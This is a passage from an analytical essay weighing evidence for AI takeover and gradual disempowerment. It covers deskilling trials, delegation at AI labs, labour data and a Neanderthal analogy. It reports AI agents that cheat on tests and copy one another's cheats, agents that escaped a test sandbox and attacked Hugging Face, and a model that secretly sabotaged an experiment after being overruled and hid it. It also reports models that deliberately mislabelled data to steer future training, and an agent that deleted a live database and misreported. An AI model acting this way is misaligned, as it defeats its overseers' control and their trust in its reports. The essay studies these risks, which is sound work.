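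*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, it took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms and covered four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a tutoring version with prompts meant to protect learning, and a control group had no AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher than the control group's with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutoring version. When pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than the control group's. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to unaided work.

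Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the pupils who used AI, including the strongest, were too optimistic about their learning. People who don't notice that they are learning less have little reason to change how they use AI.

The AI company Anthropic found a similar effect among adults in a trial it published in January 2026. It recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior, and asked them to write code with Trio, a software library none of them knew. About half an hour later, they took a quiz without AI. Programmers who had worked with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one. Those with the assistant finished the coding about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was in finding errors, a skill people need to check code that AI has written.

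Programmers who had the assistant write or repair their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had two to seven members each. Participants also chose their own approach, so the scores may differ because better programmers asked better questions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with a chatbot that would give the answer on request. After 10 to 15 minutes the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do on their own. They could skip any problem.

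| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI use | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The team excluded people who solved very few practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that filter by copying its answers. In the second trial, the team instead used a test taken before any participant had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that trial could be due to chance. Pay did not depend on correct answers in any of the trials, so some of the effect may come from lost interest more than lost ability.

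In the second fractions trial, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and the few who ignored the chatbot solved 89%. All of these groups had done about equally well beforehand on three easy fraction problems, but people who choose not to ask for answers may differ from others in ways that such a short test would not reveal. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people requested AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was removed.

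### Whether the loss lasts

None of these experiments shows that people permanently lost a skill they already had. Anthropic gave its quiz minutes after the task, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui that found a lasting deficit among undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT, but that trial measured how much new material the students retained. Nearly all these results suggest that people who let AI do the practice miss the benefit of practising.

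In the absorption model, failing to learn a skill could matter as much as forgetting it. A profession could lose a skill the way a community loses a language, when the next generation doesn't learn it, even though older members remain as capable as ever.

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% in mathematics, against 1.85% for those who got no help. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) reports a randomised trial in four high-school classes learning English. Homework sessions with GPT-4 did no harm to learning compared with ordinary homework, and one group learned significantly more. In both studies, the developers had set up the AI to teach. A pupil in a hurry can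 switch to an ordinary chatbot, which will usually give the answer when asked.

Longer records come from ordinary use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), for example, follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, without random assignment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that trials can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale, while usage data cover millions of people but contain little about what they have learned. The paper does not present the current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning across society.

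### Stories and choices that become more alike

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them first get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept help that made the stories as a whole less varied.

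This fits the cultural part of gradual disempowerment, in which people increasingly get their ideas from AI without being forced to. But it is weak evidence for such a large change, because the writers had one short task and one source of suggestions, and the experiment did not test whether the stories they later wrote alone were less original.

AI agents can also get less done when they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine AI agents chose between shared resources to complete jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents had the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent had a different number. Total demand for the most popular resource hardly changed, but the agents no longer crowded onto it in some groups while leaving it idle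 in others. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice regardless of the number. People who all ask one AI system for advice could get in each other's way like this, though the experiment involved no people.

### Groups that do worse when everyone has an agent

People increasingly send AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to deal with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this using 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce: a computing budget, a queue for code changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In each scenario they compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user. They tested up to five models and usually ran each arrangement 20 times.

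In the computing scenarios, researchers wanted more jobs done overnight than the budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams achieved 30% when their agents could message each other and 7% when they could not. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues improved the results at every team size by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own.

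In the group orders and bookings, one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often placed it before the message arrived. When the failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with about 45% when they were repeated without the block.

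AI systems can therefore cause harm without wanting to. Most of these agents were trying to serve their own users, but the users as a group still got less than they could have had. This is a small, measurable case of Kulveit and colleagues' claim that aligning each AI system with its user is not enough. It isn't a pure case, because the agents also misbehaved. In 65% to 77% of the team runs with orders and bookings, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode somebody's request. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about a person.

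The failures could also be fixed. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The experiment had no human teams, so it is unknown whether people negotiating for themselves would have done better than the agents. The experiment's most general remedy, putting one agent in charge, would have a drawback outside a laboratory, because a single system would then decide whose work or appointment came first.

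### Cheating, and how it spreads

Research on the takeover model has focused on whether AI systems do what people tell them. The most common failure is reward hacking, in which a system passes the check on a task without doing the task properly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker lists reward hacking under "Loss of control" and reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

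*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates can also vary widely within a company, as Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Small differences among the lowest rates mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

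How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of those tests. GPT-5.4 cheated about 14% of the time in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, cites a programming test on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

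Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no examples. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These experiments provide much better evidence than the story of Sydney does that behaviour can pass between AI systems without people spreading it, so they are also relevant to the absorption model.

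Cheating supports one step of the takeover argument, that training can produce behaviour its developers did not intend. It is weaker support for the later steps, because a takeover requires lasting aims and an agent that cheats to pass a test may have no aims after the test ends. But agents with short-term aims can still do damage outside a test. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program.

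### Misconduct driven by a model's own aims

Some researchers test whether an AI system that understands its instructions will work against them for reasons of its own, which is closer to the takeover model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants. In the scenario, the assistant had objected to an experiment on another AI model because it considered the experiment harmful to that model, and the project's leaders had overruled it. They ran the scenario 20 times with each model.

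Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one of these, it wrote in its reasoning that open resistance would fail, and it admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but each interfered openly at least twice, and one did so 13 times.

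These counts do not measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues were searching for misconduct and had refined the scenario using a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference at about the same rate in the other 8 runs, but a model can treat a situation as a possible test without writing that down.

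A second experiment gives firmer evidence about motives. Lynch and colleagues asked AI models to label whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an instruction in each of 18 records. It had refused on ethical grounds every time, so the right answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, a "no" would help train future models not to refuse. In another, the effect was reversed. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time in the first version and 16.7% in the second. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. Only the stated consequence differed between the versions, so it must have influenced the labels.

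Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the team had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Other records might have led those models to give more wrong labels. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer instead, which Anthropic's rules for Claude permit.

The models in both experiments were trying to prevent distress in AI systems or surveillance of people, aims with which many readers will sympathise. None of the models was seeking power. But a false label meant to shape future models serves an aim that extends beyond the task at hand, which is one of Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover attempt. Such labels also show that a model can work against its instructions because it thinks it is right.

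### Tests without real power

Carlsmith's reasoning implies that even a system with harmful goals should behave well when a takeover would almost certainly fail, as it would in nearly every test. Its record would then look the same as that of a system that would never attempt a takeover. Good behaviour in a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of safety than bad behaviour is of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, since a model that recognises a staged scene may act differently from one that believes the scene is real.

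Researchers cannot safely give a model real power over a country's banks or weapons to find out what it would do, so more runs would not solve this problem. The gap in the evidence on skill is easier to fill. A trial could follow trainee doctors or programmers for several years and test them regularly without AI. It would be hard to find enough people willing to train without AI for that long, and it will get harder as more employers expect trainees to use it.

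## Records of how much work and judgement people hand to AI

Companies, hospitals and statistical offices keep records of how people use AI in ordinary life. Nobody randomly assigned these people to use AI, so a change that follows the arrival of AI may have another cause. Many of the records also come from companies that sell AI and decide what to count and publish.

### Work that AI companies hand to their own systems

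In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic's own models rated who had led each piece of work, so the estimate depends on their judgement, and outsiders cannot check the ratings. Claude's share could also rise without people handing over any of their work. If researchers led 100 units of work in both February and August, and Claude led another 35 in August that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share that month would be 26%. People would be working as much as before but directing a smaller part of what the company does.

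Other figures from the company suggest that this kind of growth is part of the explanation. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person rose, and human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead.

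Soni reports that Anthropic screened more than a billion agent actions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Checking that many actions by hand, at one second each, would occupy about 1,700 people full time for a month, so software must do nearly all the screening. Anthropic has therefore handed much of the checking, as well as the work, to software.

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that it has handed less work to AI than Anthropic has. In October 2026 it reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because Anthropic estimated who led research work and Google counted changes to code. At Google, a person who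 corrects one line of a change might count as contributing without leading the work.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the report. A company also has reasons to sound more cautious in a safety report than in an interview.

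An outside assessment of Anthropic offers some evidence that AI is speeding up research. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

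Readers cannot fully retrace the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Across the field, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

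### Writing code and deciding what to build

People can still decide what a company builds when AI writes most of its code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. This is compatible with people steering or contributing to 88% of changes. If a developer writes ten lines of instructions and an agent turns them into a thousand lines of code, AI has written all the code, but the developer has chosen its purpose.

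The amount of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much useful work it does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked more directly at how people and AI divide decisions, using about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so people who delegate heavily do not necessarily lack expertise.

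However, decisions about how to build a system can become decisions about what it does. If a manager asks an agent to build a system for sorting job applications, the agent has to choose how to treat employment gaps, what to do with incomplete forms and which applications a person will see. The manager made the plan, but these details may determine who gets an interview, and if nobody at the company reads the code, the agent alone has chosen them.

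AI is also getting better at making the choices researchers make. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the comparison may make Claude look better than it is. It measures Claude's ability, and Anthropic could still leave the decisions to people.

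Other businesses seem to delegate heavily too. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, meaning that companies had built the model into their workflows. But that figure covers companies that connect their own software to Claude, usually to automate something, and it doesn't measure what share of all their work they have automated.

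### Doctors' skill when AI is absent

The trials with pupils and programmers mostly tested people who were learning something new. A study of colonoscopies in Poland involved doctors who already had the skill being studied. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI came into use and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI came into use and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval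 1.6 to 10.5).

The team suspects that doctors who had become used to AI were less attentive without it. But the doctors had also become much busier. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the drop. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier without it. Randomised trials have usually found that such software raises detection, so the low figure suggests that something else changed as well, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients.

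The study is still the best-known warning that experts may lose a skill they already have. A stronger test would assign some centres to adopt AI later than others and keep measuring unaided detection in both groups. It could also show whether doctors' unaided detection recovers after a few weeks without the software, which would distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill.

Handing tasks to AI can also leave people with harder work. In January 2026, Anthropic projected what would remain of various jobs without the tasks people already give to Claude. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations, while travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket sales. The projection assumes the jobs do not otherwise change and includes no data on workers' skills.

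### Judgement in conversations with Claude

People can also let AI shape what they believe and value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for three patterns that could leave people with less control over their own lives.

| Pattern | Example | Rate of severe cases |
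|---|---|---|
| Distortion of beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's unfounded theory that others are plotting against them | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distortion of value judgements | Claude pronounces a user's partner "toxic", and the user does not weigh the question | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distortion of actions | Claude writes messages to the partner, and the user sends them unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

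Mild cases were much more common, at around 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. The study also looked for circumstances that make harm more likely, such as a user being emotionally attached to Claude or treating it as an authority. Severe vulnerability, for instance during a personal crisis, was the most common of these and appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

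These rates measure only the potential for disempowerment, because conversations rarely record what users did next. A user may decide not to send a message the AI wrote, or may follow bad advice and never mention it. The low rates are somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but less so across a large service, where every million conversations would include about 770 severe cases of the first pattern alone.

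Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it could reflect a change in who gives feedback. New kinds of users may also have arrived, or existing users may have become more willing to bring personal problems to Claude. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

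Users gave these conversations more positive ratings than others. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, and some of these users expressed regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, and its customers would be slow to complain.

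A broader definition of delegation gives a much higher figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people handed consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations. Someone who asks for help with a contract is delegating a consequential task, but may still read the result carefully and make the decision themselves. The sample also includes sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, which people open to delegate work.

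### AI's words and AI's music

Changes in vocabulary are among the easiest cultural effects to count. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts and found that words chatbots favour, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT's release. From this excess, the paper estimates that researchers used AI to write or edit at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. AI probably produced most of the extra uses of these words itself, so they are better evidence that researchers delegate writing than that researchers' own use of language has changed.

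Speech is a better test of habits than writing. Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", "swift" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release in late 2022. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with AI's help. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reduced that problem in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* by analysing 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common there too, while comparable synonyms showed no consistent change.

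Some of these words may have been coming into fashion anyway, and people can pick them up from colleagues who have never used a chatbot. Podcasters who discuss technology are also more exposed to AI than most people. Even if AI caused the whole change, borrowing words is a mild form of influence. English took thousands of words from French after the Norman conquest, but people kept speaking English. In the models of language death, people stop using their language or parents stop teaching it to their children.

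On the streaming service Deezer, AI-generated music makes up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days these were more than half of all uploads, but they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, for example because someone had used bots to collect royalties. If that rate still held, real listening to AI tracks would be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

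Low demand is only one possible reason that AI-generated tracks attract few listeners on Deezer. The platform labels the tracks it identifies as AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners are less likely to come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of older music, and most new songs by human musicians attract few listeners too. A fairer comparison would follow AI and human tracks by unknown artists, uploaded on the same day and recommended equally often. The figures also leave out songs that musicians wrote partly with AI. They do show that a large volume of AI material need not displace human culture when a platform can recognise it and chooses to limit it.

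### Jobs and labour's share of income

According to the argument for gradual disempowerment, employers will need people less. The clearest early sign of this is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. They found that after late 2022, there was a relative decline of 13% in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

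Given its timing, the decline could have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The team compared workers within the same firms to allow for shocks that hit a whole company, and found a similar pattern when it left out technology firms. But employers who need to save money often stop hiring beginners first, whether or not they use AI. The decline also began before many firms could have handed much work to chatbots.

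Studies of jobs and pay have found little change. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to average earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet.

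These results can all be correct. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a large effect on them could be hidden in an average for all workers, and Denmark's employers may have responded differently from America's. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. At Anthropic, where agent use is unusually heavy, Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions now make up a smaller share of vacancies and that hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy than they used to. Few employers resemble Anthropic, but other firms could later change their hiring in the same way.

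Labour's share of income is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because it measures how much of the economy's income goes to people for their work. In American businesses outside farming, it fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The series leaves out government, so this figure is not directly comparable with the roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite for the whole economy.

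AI cannot have caused most of this decline, which began around 2000. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, earlier kinds of automation and the growth of very large firms that pay out a small part of their revenue in wages. They also disagree about how to count the income of self-employed people. AI could have contributed recently if firms used it to replace workers, or if the AI boom raised profits at chip makers and other technology companies without anyone losing a job. Only the first would mean that employers need people less. To tell the two apart, economists would have to compare wages and employment in firms that adopted AI early with those in similar firms that adopted it late.

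### Incidents in the public record

No AI system is publicly known to have taken lasting control of a company, an army or a government against people's will. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database list many smaller harms, many of them frauds and fabricated videos in which people used AI against other people. The database relies heavily on news reports, so a rising count of incidents may reflect more AI use or more press attention.

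A smaller group of incidents involves AI agents that exceeded their instructions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live business database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. In a more serious incident a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither incident required a wish for power. The Replit agent seems to have been careless in trying to finish a job, and OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test.

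Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI carrying out 80–90% of the work. The attackers remained in charge and chose the targets. The case shows how much of an attack people can delegate to AI, but it is evidence of misuse, not of an AI system pursuing its own aims.

Companies see much more than outsiders do. Anthropic's rate of one blocked action in 47,000 implies more than 21,000 blocked actions in a single month. The rate is unusually useful because it includes the total number of actions, which news reports almost never do. But a blocked action could be anything from a typing error to an attempt to disable monitoring, and the rate does not include harmful actions that the screening missed. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026 and promised to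 publish such reports regularly. These reports cannot establish how common the behaviour is, because the company chose which ones to release.

Evidence of motive is even scarcer. To tell a deliberate attempt from a mistake, investigators would need the agent's full records, including its written reasoning, and a chance to repeat the situation with small changes. The public usually gets only a short account written by the company involved. A system that was waiting for better odds of success, as in Carlsmith's analysis, would cause no incident to investigate.

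Compulsory reporting could fill part of the gap. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The public was to receive only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

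## How far the Neanderthal case carries over to AI

Writers on AI risk were already citing the Neanderthals before the genetic findings of 2026. A short exchange from July 2024, in the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), contains a good argument on each side. The post lists the conditions under which an AI system would attempt a takeover.

### The exchange between Barnett and Grunewald

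Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued that an AI system would usually have better options than a violent takeover, even if its goals were very different from people's. It could sell its services and buy what it wanted. A war would waste resources, and a system that lost could expect people to shut it down. Barnett also doubted that all AI systems would unite against all humans. A takeover by one system would threaten the goals of others, so any war for control of the world would probably have humans and AI systems on both sides. In Carlsmith's terms, Barnett thinks the best peaceful alternative is so valuable that an attack would make sense only if a system were very sure of winning.

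Erich Grunewald, who works for the research organisation Rethink Priorities but comments in a personal capacity, replied that the same considerations applied when modern humans met the Neanderthals. Violence meant losses for modern humans too, the Neanderthals had good reason to fight back, and trade might have been safer. Modern humans had no single leader and probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals still went extinct, which Grunewald attributed largely to what modern humans did. He called the analogy imperfect and offered it as one reason among several to doubt that such losses and rivalries would prevent an AI takeover.

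Grunewald's argument depends on modern humans having caused the extinction, which specialists have not established. The researchers Vaesen and colleagues surveyed gave more weight to the Neanderthals' small numbers than to anything modern humans did.

Even if modern humans were responsible, how they did it matters, because Barnett's argument is about whether an attack is worthwhile. If modern human bands simply occupied hunting grounds that Neanderthals would otherwise have resettled after a bad winter, nobody had to decide that a war was worthwhile. The case would then leave Barnett's reasoning about violence intact, but it would also show that a weaker population can disappear without a war. Grunewald's two other parallels don't require violence either. AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, and they might outnumber people and multiply faster.

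In reply, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. But he rejected the much stronger claim that a more intelligent population will generally drive the other to extinction unless the two share the same values. His logic is sound, since one case cannot establish what generally happens. But people often take precautions against things that happen only sometimes, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. Barnett agrees that AI is risky, so the practical disagreement is about how much people should give up to reduce the risk.

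His evidence against the stronger claim is less convincing. He points out that almost nobody else fully shares his values, yet other people have not violently disempowered him. But people have similar abilities, live under laws that protect them from one another, and depend on one another's work. Much more capable AI systems might have none of these reasons for restraint.

A thought experiment that reverses the roles has the same weakness. Suppose scientists brought back the Neanderthals, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than everyone else, and integrated them into society. Few people would expect them to exterminate humanity, even if they could win a war. But that is partly because we imagine them growing up in human families, with human friends and perhaps human spouses. The dispute is over whether AI systems will have comparable ties to people.

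Barnett also said that humanity's best hope of long-term survival may be to merge with AI, perhaps as the Neanderthals did with modern humans. Given the genetic evidence, this is a modest hope. Some early mixed families have billions of living descendants, but later ones left few or none, and no Neanderthal group survived as a distinct population.

### Whether the more intelligent side won

Both claims in Barnett's reply concern a more intelligent population and a less intelligent one, but he considers the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent rather weak. Archaeologists had long assumed, for instance, that modern humans' slender flint blades were more efficient than Neanderthals' broader flakes. Experimenters who spent three years making and comparing both found no such advantage.

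In *All together now* (2024), the geneticist Razib Khan suggests that the decisive difference may have been social. He imagines two bands of primates, one with bigger brains and more independence, the other with a compulsion to socialise and imitate. The imitators might win because a useful invention by one of them soon spreads to all.

If Khan is right, the Neanderthal case does not show that superior intelligence wins, so it is not a precedent for arguments that rely on AI outthinking people. But AI systems are also exceptionally good at sharing what they learn. A developer who trains a model to do something new can give the skill to every running copy, whereas people have to teach each new generation from the beginning. Vaid found in experiments on cheating that AI agents also copy one another readily, though the teams of agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested often cooperated poorly.

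### What could stand for interbreeding

Interbreeding produced people with ancestors in both populations, and their descendants kept inheriting Neanderthal DNA without further contact between the two. Humans and AI share no genes, so applying the absorption model to them requires something else that mixes and lasts. The candidates are training on human writing, brain implants, and institutions in which people and AI work together.

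Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, so the human contribution to AI is far larger than the Neanderthal contribution to people outside Africa, which is 2% of their DNA. But training a model does not remove anybody from the human population. A novelist whose books are used for training still has her books, her readers and her family, whereas the Neanderthals had fewer children of their own when some of their children grew up among modern humans.

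The human share of training text could nevertheless shrink in much the same way as the Neanderthal share of genes. If developers replaced 10% of the remaining human text with AI-written text for each new generation of models, about 35% of the original human text would be left after ten generations. The comparison fails because AI-written text itself descends from human text, while the modern human genes that entered a Neanderthal tribe were not copies of Neanderthal ones. Even a model that learned only from other models would therefore use language that came from people.

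Brain implants seem closer to interbreeding because they join human and machine in one body, but they would spread more like a custom than a gene. The child of two people with implants is born with an ordinary brain and would need surgery to get an implant. Implants could spread only as long as somebody kept making them and people kept choosing them.

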